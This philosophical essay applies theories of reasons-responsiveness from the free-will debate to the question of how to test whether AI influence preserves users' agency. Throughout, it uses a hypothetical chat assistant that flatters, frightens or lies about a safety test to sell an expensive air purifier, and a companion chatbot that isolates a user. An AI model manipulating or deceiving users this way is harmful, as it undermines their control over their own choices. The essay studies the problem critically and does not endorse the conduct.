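# Reasons-responsiveness as a test of whether AI preserves human agency

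## What does it mean to respond to reasons, and why test AI influence by it?

Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to recognise reasons for and against an action and to act differently because of them. Philosophers developed the idea in the debate about free will to specify when people control their actions well enough to be held responsible for them. It also interests people who study how AI systems affect their users, because they need to distinguish influence that helps someone choose from influence that takes the choice away.

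Suppose a woman with hay fever asks a chat assistant whether to buy a $400 air purifier. The assistant might accurately tell her that the machine removes pollen, that its filters cost $60 a year, and that the $150 model is too weak for a room as large as hers. Or it might flatter her as someone who refuses to compromise on her health, talk about lung disease until she panics, or falsely claim that the $150 model failed a safety test. She might buy the $400 machine in every case and be just as pleased with it, so neither her choice nor her satisfaction shows whether she was in control.

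We might be able to tell by asking what she would have done if the facts had been different. If her room had been half the size, the $150 model would have been enough. The informed buyer would have learned this and saved $250. A badly frightened buyer might have bought the big machine anyway, because the size of the room no longer affected her choice, though it should have.

### Reasons, and responding to them

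Philosophers use the word "reason" in two ways. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not the person recognises it. A motivating reason is the consideration she acts on. One fact can be both. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it, and may also be her motivating reason. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. In *Reasons and motivation* (1997), Parfit gives a case where the two are entirely separate, in which he jumps into a canal because of a mistaken belief. The belief gives him a motivating reason, but nothing in fact favours jumping. If he fails to notice that the canal is frozen, the ice is an excellent reason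 to stay out, but it cannot motivate him because he does not know about it.

The buyer who hears the false story about the safety test is in much the same position. The story influences her even though it gives her no real reason to act. She never learns that the cheaper model passed the test, a fact that counts in its favor.

Responding to a reason requires both receptivity and reactivity. Receptivity is seeing that a consideration counts for or against an action, and reactivity is choosing differently because of a reason one has recognised. Someone who knows that the cheaper machine would do, but buys the expensive one because she was swayed by flattery, is receptive but fails to react. A buyer who has been misled about the machines fails at receptivity, though she would react at once if she learned the truth. This makes deception awkward to test for. Telling her the missing fact removes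 the cause of her failure, so a researcher who does this and watches her change her mind will find her fully responsive.

The reasons must also be sufficient, meaning strong enough to justify acting otherwise. For example, a buyer who ignores a two-dollar saving has not lost control.

### Where the idea comes from

Compatibilism is the view that free will or moral responsibility is possible even if earlier events determine every event. If they do, everything anyone does follows from the distant past and the laws of nature, so it seems that nobody could ever have done anything else. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, compatibilists reply that irresistible urges, coercion and brainwashing constrain a person, but causation alone does not.

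Early compatibilists such as Thomas Hobbes and David Hume thought of freedom as doing what one wants without hindrance. Their successors added that a person could have done otherwise if she would have done so had she wanted to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives a counterexample in which Danielle has a psychological condition that makes her incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, unaware of this, offers her a blond puppy and a black one, and she happily picks up the black one. She would have taken the blond puppy had she wanted to, but she could not want to, so she could not have chosen it.

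The frightened buyer's predicament is a milder version of Danielle's. The buyer would have kept her money if she had wanted to, but the fear changed what she wanted.

Later compatibilists therefore looked at the reasons behind what a person wants. The most influential account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They call the process that actually produces a choice the mechanism, and they say a person has guidance control when that mechanism is the person's own and is moderately responsive to reasons.

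### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Rational persuasion influences people by offering them reasons, as the informing assistant does. Coercion gets someone to act by threatening to make the alternatives much worse. An assistant would be coercing the woman if it threatened to lock her out of her email unless she bought the purifier. Manipulation is a third kind of influence that interferes with how a person decides, though philosophers dispute its exact definition. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

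The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with ten everyday tactics, including exaggerating the advantages of one option, playing on a fear, nagging, and making someone doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on the influencer's advice. An assistant whose job is to give advice could gradually start using that last tactic without anyone noticing.

Philosophers of free will usually use "manipulation" to mean something much more drastic: global manipulation, in which a neuroscientist or a program of brainwashing reprograms most of a person's values and beliefs. According to the same entry, few people have explored how the everyday kind relates to the drastic kind. Philosophers built the theory of reasons-responsiveness with hypnosis and brainwashing in mind, so it is an open question how well it works on a pushy conversation about an air purifier.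 Real conversations also mix the categories, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that particular acts of influence may not fit neatly into any of them.

### Why it appeals to people who want a measure

Whether a person responds to reasons depends on what they would do if the reasons changed, and an experimenter can test this by changing them. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a shopping experiment that closely resembles the purifier case. Participants browsed a real catalogue of eBooks and picked one to receive afterwards. The experimenters had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them by placing them higher in ordinary search results, listing them first in a chatbot's suggestions, or having a chatbot argue for them. Then they told participants about the sponsorship and let them choose again. The second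 choice is a small test of responsiveness, since the shopper has a new fact that bears on how far to trust the recommendation. The test is imperfect because a shopper who sticks with her book may be ignoring the fact or may simply like the book.

Researchers can use this test without taking a position on determinism. They can compare what people do with and without the fact, even if physics fixed the shopper's second choice in advance.

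The test also doesn't require proof of what the influencer intended, which is a considerable advantage when the influencer is an AI system. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, gives the example of Alice, who scrolls past photographs of her friends at parties, grows dissatisfied with her own quiet evenings, sees an advertisement and buys two concert tickets. The site's algorithm has learned that users like her click on such advertisements after seeing such photographs. Most accounts of manipulation require an intention, but Graff can't confidently attribute one to the company, its employees or the algorithm. Companies control their public statements too tightly for these to reveal much, no single employee need have foreseen the effect, and whether algorithms have intentions is highly controversial. He proposes to judge the influence by the predictable risk it creates for the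 user's autonomy, meaning roughly her ability to make her own choices and shape her own life. His first condition for autonomy is the capacity to act for normative reasons.

Leaving intention out of the test makes it harder to tell manipulation from innocent influence. In a variation on the story, a friend named Brandon happens to message Alice about the concert at the same low moment. Her decision may be just as poor, but hardly anyone would accuse Brandon of manipulating her. A measure of responsiveness alone would give the two episodes the same score. Graff separates them by adding that the influencer must have been able to predict the risk and avoid it, and he compares the site to a negligent housing company whose building falls on its tenants. A low score is therefore evidence that someone lost control, but assigning blame requires further facts, which may well include intention. *The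 Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* treats malign intent, or indifference to the interests of the person influenced, as one hallmark of impermissible influence.

### Other ways to lose agency, and the feeling of having it

People mean several things by a loss of agency. In *SHAPE*, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023) collected reasons why influence may be unethical and grouped them under secrecy, harm, agency, privacy and exogeneity (serving someone else's interests). Under agency they list five reasons, which they expect to overlap: influence may remove options, impose conditional costs or offers, occur without consent, bypass reason, or be irresistible.

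A responsiveness test is best suited to detecting bypassed reason and irresistibility. If repetition has bypassed the buyer's reasoning, or she can't resist the flattery, then changing the reasons should not change her choice. Removed options are harder to detect. An assistant that never mentions the $150 model has removed an option, but the buyer may still weigh the remaining ones sensibly, and a tester would see the loss only by including the reasons to buy the hidden model. A discount that ends at midnight is a conditional offer, and someone who hurries to take it is responding to a reason. As for consent, a buyer may never have agreed to a sales pitch and still not be fooled by it. An assistant could therefore do well on responsiveness and remain open to other objections on the list. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues also point out that people sometimes accept less agency for good purposes,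 such as when they follow a recipe or a set course of study.

Asking users whether they felt in control would be much easier, but it would miss influence they don't notice. A checklist in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) includes a similar item, on whether the organisation assesses if users experience the interaction as coercive or misleading. The flattered buyer would report neither. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) uses the term "stealth influence" for pressure that a system exerts under the guise of care or expertise, so that the user decides without noticing it, and concludes that surface consent is not evidence of autonomy. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) draws a similar contrast between felt and real agency. That the buyer pressed the "buy" button herself also proves little. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that when an AI system generates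 an artifact for a user, keeping the final choice to use it does not by itself establish control over what it does.

### What a working test would have to provide

The same checklist leaves each organisation to define its own criteria for separating legitimate influence from manipulation. An operational test would have to supply those criteria, starting with something observable. Given a stated set of, say, ten sufficient reasons not to buy the purifier, a researcher can count how many the buyer recognises and how many change her choice. The share she recognises is her receptivity score, and the share that change her choice is her reactivity score. Both scores are only as good as the set of reasons someone has written for the test.

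The test also needs a baseline for measuring any loss, which could be the situation without the AI influence or with some other influence. Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen have objected to accounts like Graff's on the grounds that people often fail to act autonomously anyway, because accidental features of their surroundings influence them. Graff answers that autonomy comes in degrees, and that the worry is about leaving people "substantially less autonomous than they would otherwise be". The result therefore depends on the comparison chosen. In the eBook experiment, the experimenters chose a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored, so shoppers unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about a fifth of the time. The persuasive chatbot may look less alarming when compared with ordinary search results that favour sponsored books. For someone who has relied on an assistant for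 a year, the right comparison may be with her earlier self. *Situating Vulnerability* describes users who gradually stop formulating their own reasons and stop consulting people who might disagree, in steps too small to notice.

The test also needs a threshold for "substantially". No experiment will set it, because it depends partly on how much loss of control people will accept for convenience and on how much is at stake in the choice.

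Finally, the test's results have to agree with clear cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* reports wide agreement that brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy, but no consensus on why. A test can still be checked against such cases without a settled theory of them. It should show a severe loss of autonomy in someone who has been brainwashed, and no loss in the woman who bought the machine because she heard accurate facts about pollen and filters, however strongly those facts swayed her.

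### Responsibility is a different aim

Philosophers set their thresholds to determine when a person can fairly be praised or blamed, whereas a test of AI influence is meant to show whether a user has kept control over her choices. The two can differ. In a chapter of O'Connor and Sandis's *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action* (2010), Fischer holds that responsibility is necessary for autonomy but not sufficient. A weak-willed person who acts against her own judgement acts freely enough to be responsible, but Fischer doubts that she acts autonomously. In *The Relationship between Autonomous and Morally Responsible Agency* (2005), Michael McKenna argued that neither is necessary for the other, because autonomy requires more control than responsibility but less knowledge. Nomy Arpaly warns more generally against assuming that a theory of autonomy has significant implications for moral responsibility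 or applied ethics.

Agency may also involve more than responsiveness. Graff's second condition for autonomy is that a person's reasons cohere with her commitments and plans. If Alice has decided to spend her evenings learning French but keeps going out instead, each time for a decent reason, she is responsive but not fully autonomous, because those reasons don't fit her plan.

Testing AI influence only by whether the person is still responsible for her choice would set the threshold far too low. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a person can be responsible for a choice even if very few reasons would have changed it. Suppose that before the conversation, eight of the ten reasons on the researcher's list would have stopped the woman from buying the purifier, and that after half an hour of talk about lung disease, only a price of $5,000 would. She may still be responsible for the purchase, and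 her husband may fairly complain about the money. But the assistant has made her unresponsive to seven of the eight reasons that would have stopped her.

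## When does a choice count as reasons-responsive?

Fischer and Ravizza's theory begins with a thought experiment that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. A man named Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, and if it isn't what he wants, he will change Jones's decision with a threat, hypnosis or direct interference with his brain. Black would rather not reveal himself, so he waits. Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt concluded that Jones is as responsible as he would have been without Black.

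Critics asked how Black knows what Jones will decide. If an earlier sign guarantees the decision, the story assumes determinism, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility won't agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones might still decide the other way. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, accepts that he has no decisive argument, only considerations that might persuade a fair-minded person.

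The case is also a problem for any simple test of responsiveness. If Jones had different reasons, Black would step in and make him do the same thing, so Jones looks unresponsive. Yet without Black, the deliberation that actually produced his act would have led to a different choice if his reasons had been different. Fischer and Ravizza therefore hold this mechanism fixed and consider how it would respond to other reasons, leaving Black out because he played no part in the act. Jones lacks what they call regulative control, the power to do otherwise, but he has guidance control.

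An experimenter could encounter a real version of Black, the standby manipulator in Frankfurt's thought experiment. Suppose a shopping assistant is set up to flatter anyone who leans towards a $150 air purifier into buying the $400 one. A woman with a large room chooses the $400 purifier based on accurate information, so the assistant never flatters her. If the experimenter repeats the conversation with a smaller room, she leans towards the cheaper purifier, the assistant flatters her, and she buys the $400 one again. The experimenter might then wrongly conclude that her original choice was not responsive to reasons, even though flattery played no part in it.

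If only the actual process matters, scenarios that never happened may seem irrelevant. *Reasons Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* calls this the challenge of irrelevance and replies that such scenarios can give information about what caused the act. Fischer similarly answers that we call a sugar lump soluble because of what it would do in water, but solubility is still a property of the dry lump.

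### Strong, weak and moderate responsiveness

The most demanding standard is strong responsiveness. Whenever the mechanism operates and there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the person must recognise the reason, choose accordingly and carry out the choice. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, an article on autism and the theory, uses the example of a weak-willed shoplifter to show the problem with this standard. His desire to steal isn't overwhelming and he knows that stealing is wrong, but he steals anyway. He isn't strongly responsive, because he ignored a sufficient reason not to steal. The standard would therefore excuse him and everyone else who knowingly does wrong.

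Weak responsiveness requires only one possible scenario in which the same mechanism operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the person recognises that reason and does otherwise. People who hardly seem in control can meet this standard. In the same article, a second shoplifter meets it even though he would put the item back only if an angsty teenager at the café next door were reading the novel *Ham on Rye*.

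Someone does not become reasons-responsive just because she would act differently in more scenarios, as McKenna notes in a 2005 paper on reactivity, following Fischer and Ravizza. In his example, Edwina would treat Edward differently only if he wore a Yankees cap. If a Beatles song or a smell of garlic would also change how she treats him, she responds to three things, but her behavior makes no more sense. So a researcher who counts the reasons that move someone also has to check that they fit together.

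Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, the online edition of a chapter from their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, settle on a standard in between. Moderate responsiveness requires more of an agent in recognizing reasons than in acting on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea with Matilda, who is enjoying a dance so much that she wouldn't stop waltzing for $100, but who needs money and would stop for $1,000. Her conduct follows a sane pattern if she would also stop for any larger sum and for other incentives of similar weight, but not if she would stop only for exactly $1,000. She need not respond to every good reason. If she heard about her mother's serious accident, said that she really ought to go and help, and kept waltzing, she could still pass, as long as she would respond to a rich and stable range of other reasons.

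*A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) sets out the definitions of regular receptivity and weak reactivity. A mechanism is regularly receptive if there are possible scenarios in which it operates and the person recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and those scenarios form an understandable pattern. For example, someone who buys a $50 concert ticket should be able to see that $5 million would be too much, and if she does, she should also see that $6 million would be. At least some of the reasons she recognises must be moral. A mechanism is weakly reactive if there is at least one scenario in which she recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason, which need not be moral.

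These definitions are more lenient than the story about Matilda suggests, because they require a pattern only in what she recognises. If she saw that $1,001 is a better reason to stop than $1,000 but would stop only for $1,000, she would still satisfy both definitions, because her recognition follows a pattern and she reacts in one case.

To judge whether the pattern of recognition is understandable, Fischer and Ravizza imagine a third party interviewing the person about actual and hypothetical situations. The interviewer takes the person's preferences, values and beliefs into account, and requires only that the pattern be minimally grounded in reality. A researcher could actually conduct such an interview, but it would miss a lot. For example, the woman who believes the cheaper purifier failed a safety test would give sensible answers throughout, since anyone who believed that would avoid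 the purifier.

An interview can also make reasons easier to recognise than they were at the time. The article on autism reports a study by Peterson and Bowler (2000) that asked participants what would have happened if some event had not occurred. Of the autistic participants who answered correctly, 44 percent also passed a standard test of predicting how someone with a false belief will act, against 76 percent in the comparison group. Peterson and Bowler attributed the gap to the question describing the unreal situation, whereas in the false-belief test participants had to think of it themselves. Similarly, a shopper might agree at once that her room is small when an interviewer mentions it, even if it would never have occurred to her while the assistant was talking. A receptivity score based only on prompted answers would therefore be too high.

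### Does reacting to one reason show a capacity to react to any?

Fischer and Ravizza accept a single reaction as enough because they think reactivity is "all of a piece". If a mechanism can turn one recognised reason into action, they argue, it can do so with any reason the person recognises.

They need this claim because, if determinism is true, the weak-willed shoplifter with the same past and the same reason not to steal will always steal. Evidence that his mechanism could have reacted to that reason therefore has to come from scenarios in which he has a different one. McKenna and Paul Russell have pointed out the irony of then blaming him for ignoring one reason because he would react to others. McKenna suggests keeping the reason the same and varying the person's background beliefs, which is close to a proposal by the philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji. An experimenter could do this fairly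 easily by telling every shopper that the cheaper machine is big enough for the room and varying what they believe about how noisy the larger one is.

The claim is hard to believe in cases of fear and addiction. Alfred Mele's example is Fred, whose agoraphobia is so severe that he has not left his house in ten years, whatever his family has offered him. He misses his daughter's wedding, but he is even more afraid of fire, and if the house had been burning that day, he would have run out and gone to the wedding. One reason would have moved him, so he counts as responsive. In *Replies*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) accept this result. They say Fred's urge to stay inside is strong but not irresistible, which makes him importantly different from someone with an irresistible urge or someone whose brain a manipulator controls. They hold him responsible for staying at home but would not blame him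 for it.

That may be reasonable as a claim about responsibility, but it is much less useful for judging how much control Fred has, because it groups him with a man who skipped the wedding to watch football. Fischer was later willing to strengthen the reactivity condition with "spheres of responsiveness", so that reacting to something as extreme as a fire would not necessarily show enough responsiveness for responsibility. He added that a person who can react to any reason may still find it very difficult to do so in a particular situation. We are usually worried about that difficulty in cases of everyday manipulation.

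Fischer and Ravizza treat the case of Brown differently. Brown is addicted to a highly pleasurable drug called Plezu, and would give it up only if a strong reason gave him considerably more energy or focus. They conclude that he would then be acting from a different mechanism, so his reaction is no evidence about the mechanism behind his ordinary drug-taking. If the mechanism were the same, it could react to strong reasons without being able to react to weaker ones, and reactivity would not be all of a piece. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports McKenna's objection that nothing supports their reading over the simpler one that a single mechanism reacts only to strong reasons. I would add Fred's case to this objection. A raging fire presumably gives him extra energy too, so by the same reasoning his escape is no evidence about the state he was in on the day of the wedding.

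Todd and Tognazzini list McKenna, Gary Watson and Derk Pereboom among the critics of the all-of-a-piece claim, and note that Fischer now thinks the theory can survive without it. Their own objection concerns how people recognize reasons. In their example, Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can see that Jessica's pain is a reason not to slap her, and the same for everyone else, but inexplicably he cannot see that your pain is a reason not to slap you. He passes Fischer and Ravizza's test because his recognition is regular enough, since nobody's is perfect, and he reacts to reasons in other cases. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not see. If Fischer and Ravizza reply that Tony's pattern of recognition makes no sense, they would also have to excuse him if he slapped Jessica, even though he knows why he shouldn't.

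Todd and Tognazzini prefer to repair the account by adding a condition that the person must be able to recognise the actual reason against what she did. This matters for AI influence, which could also leave someone unable to respond only to particular reasons. A companion chatbot might leave a man able to take advice from anyone except his sister. A general test of his judgement would miss this, so a tester would have to ask about his sister specifically.

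### Which mechanism should a tester hold fixed?

Brown's case depends on when one mechanism ends and another begins, and Fischer and Ravizza offer examples and intuitions but no general rule. Haji offers one. He holds fixed the desire that leads to the act and the person's evaluative scheme, which is the set of values she uses to judge what to do. On his view, a desire stays the same as long as its motivational base, meaning everything that strengthens or weakens it, stays the same. A severe addict's desire for a drug has such a strong base that only something like the fear of immediate death would overcome it. Haji can therefore say that the addict's mechanism responds to too few reasons, without claiming that a new mechanism takes over whenever the addict resists.

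Haji's rule would require testing the buyer whom the assistant has frightened with talk of lung disease while she is still frightened, because her sensible answers the next morning would come from a different motivational base. But if a tester tells her that her lungs are healthy and she calms down, the base of her desire has also changed. Her change of mind would then seem not to count as a response by the original mechanism, even though listening to a reassuring fact is a good way of responding to reasons.

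Carl Ginet proposed dropping mechanisms and asking whether the agent, as she actually was at the time, would have recognised and acted on a suitable pattern of reasons. McKenna later developed an agent-based theory of this kind. Such a theory suits an experimenter, who can observe people but not mechanisms. Fischer found Ginet's idea attractive but suspected that the old problem would return, because we would still have to say what belongs to the agent "as she actually was". Ginet's proposal leaves open whether the woman at eleven at night, after half an hour of alarming conversation, is the same agent for this purpose as the woman at breakfast.

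Choosing the mechanism is even harder with an assistant, which may do some of the deliberating. *Toward a Mechanistic Account of Extended Cognition* observes that we normally expect to find the mechanism behind a person's abilities inside that person. On this view, the mechanism is the buyer's own deliberation, and the assistant only supplies her with considerations. But philosophers of extended cognition discuss thinking that depends on components outside the body, and on the extended view the mechanism is the buyer and the assistant together.

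The two views require different experiments. To test the buyer's own deliberation, a researcher would keep the assistant's messages the same, change a fact such as the size of the room, make sure she knows about the change, and see what she buys. To test the buyer and assistant together, the researcher would change the fact and let the assistant answer again. An honest assistant would then recommend the smaller machine, and a buyer who accepts whatever it recommends would score very well without weighing anything herself. The same buyer would score badly with an assistant that promotes the $400 model whatever the size of the room.

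Fischer and Ravizza's theory does not settle whether to hold fixed the buyer's own deliberation or the combined process of buyer and assistant. They also require that the mechanism be the person's own, which depends on how she came to have it. For a study of whether people keep control over their choices, holding the buyer's own deliberation fixed seems better, since the score for the pair could rise even as she stops thinking. The pair's score is still useful because it shows whether her reliance on the assistant is safe.

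### What rival theories would look at

Other compatibilists think control depends on how parts of a person's mind fit together. Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from higher-order desires about which desires to act on. A person acts freely when she identifies with the desire that moves her. By 1987 he took this to mean that she has an unopposed higher-order desire to act on it and judges that further deliberation would not change her mind. He later added that her endorsement must be active, to exclude an addict who has given up the struggle. A tester following Frankfurt would ask the buyer whether she wants to be moved by her wish for the expensive machine, whether any part of her objects, and whether more thought would make a difference. A survey could easily include these questions, but a buyer whom the assistant has flattered for her high standards may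 endorse her desire wholeheartedly and so pass the test.

For Watson, a person is free when her motivation agrees with her judgement about what is best. A tester could apply this by asking shoppers to rank the purifiers by merit, separately from the purchase, and looking for people who bought one they had ranked low. This would identify a buyer who gives in to a desire against her own judgement, but not one whose judgement the assistant has changed along with her desire.

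David Velleman asked why a person's value judgements, or any other part of her mind, should have the authority to speak for her. Michael Bratman's answer is that her plans and self-governing policies have this authority because they tie her activities together over time, much as her identity does. To apply this answer, the tester would need to record the woman's plans before the conversation, for example that she intends to spend no more than $200 on appliances this year. The tester could then flag a frightened buyer who spends $400. But the same check would flag the informed buyer who sensibly broke her budget after learning that her room really is too large for the cheaper model, so a broken plan is only a sign that the choice needs a closer look.

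Susan Wolf and Dana Nelkin stay closer to Fischer and Ravizza. They hold that a responsible person must be able to recognise good reasons and act on them. Their views are asymmetrical, in that someone who does the right thing for the right reasons need not have been able to do otherwise, but someone who acts badly must have been able to act well. To apply this approach, someone would first have to decide which machine was right. The tester would then ask whether the people who bought the wrong one could have seen that it was wrong and acted on that, but would not need to check whether the informed buyer could have been talked out of a sound purchase.

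According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, defenders of reasons-responsiveness think control explains compulsion better than metaphors about a "real self" do. Their approach also has a practical advantage over Frankfurt's and Watson's, which rely on endorsements and judgements that an AI assistant may already have changed. A tester can change the facts and watch what people do, which provides some evidence beyond the person's own view of herself. Bratman's record of earlier plans also provides such evidence and would be a useful addition.

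### Who would fail?

If a chatbot flattered, frightened and lied to a thousand shoppers, and most of them bought a $400 purifier, nearly all of the buyers would pass Fischer and Ravizza's responsiveness condition. They would recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, including some moral reasons, and at least one reason would change their purchase. The flattered shoppers would see that $5 million is too much to pay, that $6 million is too, and that it is wrong to buy a machine stolen from a hospital. The frightened shoppers would probably see these things as well, and would put the machine back if it caught fire. The shoppers who believed the lie can recognise and act on reasons as well as anyone, but they lack a fact.

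The people who fail the test are those who have irresistible urges or whose minds someone else controls directly. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues apply guidance control to influence and conclude that people are not responsible for what they do through mechanisms they cannot resist. They give flattery and seduction as examples of techniques that make influence difficult to resist. But a person subject to flattery that is merely difficult to resist is in the same position as Fred, who passes the test despite his agoraphobia.

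A company could therefore truthfully report that almost every customer of its manipulative chatbot remained moderately reasons-responsive. An honest chatbot would get almost the same result. To tell the two chatbots apart, a tester would need the customers' reactivity scores and a record of how strong a reason it took to change each purchase.

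## Can a degree of responsiveness be calculated?

Fischer and Ravizza's condition is either met or not met, so it doesn't show a decline in responsiveness that stays above the threshold. A buyer who has stopped acting on most good reasons can still meet it, just as a student whose score drops from 95 to 41 still passes an exam with a pass mark of 40.

Courts have faced the same problem for centuries. Kaiserman recounts in *Moore on Degrees of Responsibility* (2023) that the seventeenth-century English lawyer Matthew Hale accepted that people could be partly insane but thought partial insanity excused no crime. His Scottish contemporary George Mackenzie wanted to reduce the punishment in proportion to the insanity. Insanity remained an all-or-nothing defence in Scotland, but juries began to convict people and recommend mercy. In 1867 a judge invited a jury to convict a man of culpable homicide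 instead of murder because of his state of mind.

Fischer and Ravizza allow blameworthiness to vary but treat responsibility itself as all-or-nothing. Other philosophers have tried to make responsiveness a matter of degree.

### How far away is a different choice?

In *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, Coates and Swenson (2012) start with two friends who each promised to pick you up at the airport and never came. Marcia has been depressed and had trouble getting off the couch. Thomas knew he ought to go, but one of his favourite movies was on television. Both pass Fischer and Ravizza's test, since either would have left home to collect a million dollars or escape a fire. Yet Thomas seems to deserve more blame.

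Coates and Swenson explain this by how much would have had to change before each friend acted on a sufficient reason. Thomas would have gone if he had felt slightly less lazy or if the television schedule had been different. Marcia would not have felt like doing anything in a wide range of circumstances, so it would have taken something like the fire or the money to get her to act. On their account, a person is more reactive the closer the nearest possible situation in which the same mechanism operates and the person acts on a sufficient reason to do otherwise is to what actually happened.

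By "distance," Coates and Swenson mean dissimilarity, an idea they borrow from David Lewis's theory of statements about what would have happened if things had been different. They give no formula for it. A world with one extra blade of grass on someone's lawn is very close to ours, but counting the differences doesn't always work. Suppose a climber reaches the top of El Capitan safely. In one alternative, he slips, gravity briefly fails, and he floats to the top. In another, he slips and falls to his death. The first may share more facts with what happened, but the second is closer because the law of gravity still holds. Coates and Swenson conclude that similarity has to be judged as a whole. They can therefore rank Thomas above Marcia, but they can't calculate by how much.

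They treat receptivity separately and let it vary in two ways. One is the range of reasons a person recognizes, as when a wine expert notices considerations that most people miss. The other is how intelligible the person's pattern of recognizing reasons is. Someone short of money who sees that a $1,000 Super Bowl ticket is too expensive, but not that a $500 ticket is, has a less intelligible pattern than someone who sees both.

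Coates and Swenson compare two robbers to show why receptivity needs its own measure. Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, have each robbed a convenience store. Either would have stopped on noticing the security cameras, so they are about equally reactive. But Alexandra has less experience of life and a weaker grasp of the moral reasons against robbery, so Coates and Swenson think she is less responsible. They grant that receptivity and reactivity are harder to separate in real cases, since teenagers also struggle to control their impulses, and depression narrows both the reasons a person notices and those she acts on.

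Measuring reactivity by distance can give odd results, because the nearest situation in which the agent acts differently may be near for irrelevant reasons. In an example from Kaiserman, Alan gives in to temptation and eats a slice of cake, unaware that Becky has poisoned it. She very nearly confesses, and if she had, he would have left the cake alone. A situation in which he refuses it is therefore very close, but for reasons unrelated to how well he can resist cake. Kaiserman directs this example at remarks by the legal philosopher Michael Moore, but it is also a problem for Coates and Swenson's account. They can partly answer it because they exclude facts that are causally isolated from the act, such as the presence of a neuroscientist who stands by but never intervenes. They could perhaps exclude Becky's unspoken confession too, but a tester would then have to decide for every such fact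 whether it belongs to the process that led to the choice.

A distance measure also gives people with strong preferences too low a score. If someone loves cake, every situation in which she chooses to refuse it is remote, yet she may have perfect control over what she eats. Kaiserman therefore suggests a ratio, which divides the distance to the nearest situation in which she chooses otherwise by the distance to the nearest one in which she chooses otherwise and also does so. (His wording inverts the fraction, but he wants it to run from 1 down towards 0, which requires this order.) Suppose the cake lover would need a change of size 6 to decide against the cake, and no further change to carry out her decision. Her ratio is 6/6, or 1. A drug addict might need a change of size 2 to decide against the drug but size 8 to decide against it and succeed, which gives 2/8, or 0.25. The ratio ranks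 them sensibly, but using it still requires a way to assign the sizes.

Coates and Swenson's measure has a more serious problem as a test of AI influence. Like Fischer and Ravizza's threshold, it depends on a single possible situation. Imagine a woman who subscribes to a fitness app after a flattering AI assistant has talked her out of caring about the price, the contract and her privacy. Her phone is almost full. With slightly less free space, the app would not have installed, and she would have declined the subscription for that good reason. The nearest situation in which she acts on a sufficient reason is therefore very close, so she counts as highly reactive even though almost nothing else could have stopped her.

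### Counting situations instead

Kaiserman also mentions the option of taking many situations in which the person has a sufficient reason to do otherwise and finding the proportion in which she acts on it, instead of measuring the distance to one situation. The woman with the full phone would then score low, because she responds in only one situation out of many.

But the proportion depends on which situations the researcher counts. The woman would refuse the app at any absurdly high price, so a company could push her score towards 100 percent by including a million dollars, two million dollars and so on. A proportion is meaningful only relative to a stated list of situations, and the list should not repeat the same reason.

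*Reasons-sensitivity and degrees of free will* (Kaiserman, 2020) starts from the idea that an action is free to the extent that the person was sensitive to reasons in performing it. Kaiserman's later article on Moore explains this sensitivity by what actually caused the action, rather than by what the person would have done in other circumstances. For example, Alan and Betty both eat cake because they want some. If the cake were poisoned, Alan would leave it, but Betty would eat it anyway because she is pathologically unable to weigh her reasons about food against her other reasons. The absence of poison is therefore one of the causes of Alan's eating, but not of Betty's. For Kaiserman, a person is responsible to the degree that her action was caused by reasons for it and by the absence of reasons against it.

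Kaiserman's reason comes from Frankfurt's story of Black and Jones, to which he adds a version where the standby interference is inside the person. Alan eats cake for ordinary reasons, but he has a dormant compulsive disorder that would have taken over if he had badly wanted to refuse. Kaiserman thinks Alan is fully responsible.

On this view, a proportion is evidence of responsiveness rather than a definition of it. A researcher can't directly observe the absence of poison influencing Alan. The practical test is to see what he does when he believes the cake is poisoned, while checking that nothing new, such as the disorder, is causing his behavior instead.

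Good choices need the same testing. Kaiserman describes a child who resists one marshmallow to get two later, but who would have given in at another time of day or if the marshmallow had been a different colour. The child did the sensible thing but was only partly sensitive to the reason for it. Likewise, a shopper who declines a bad offer may just have been lucky. A careful tester would repeat the offer with irrelevant details changed, such as the colour of the "buy" button, and see whether she still declines.

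### Watching one person over time

The philosopher Nicole Vincent also doubts that a response in another possible situation can justify blaming or punishing someone for what they actually did. She proposes checking whether the mechanism responds to reasons often enough over a span of time in the actual world. She takes no firm position on how long the span should be.

Applied to purchases, her approach would give weight to whether people correct their mistakes. A buyer who panics and orders a $400 air purifier, then returns it two days later, has corrected the mistake herself, while a subscriber who pays for an app for a year without ever opening it has not. A long record could also show a slow decline that no test of a single conversation would detect.

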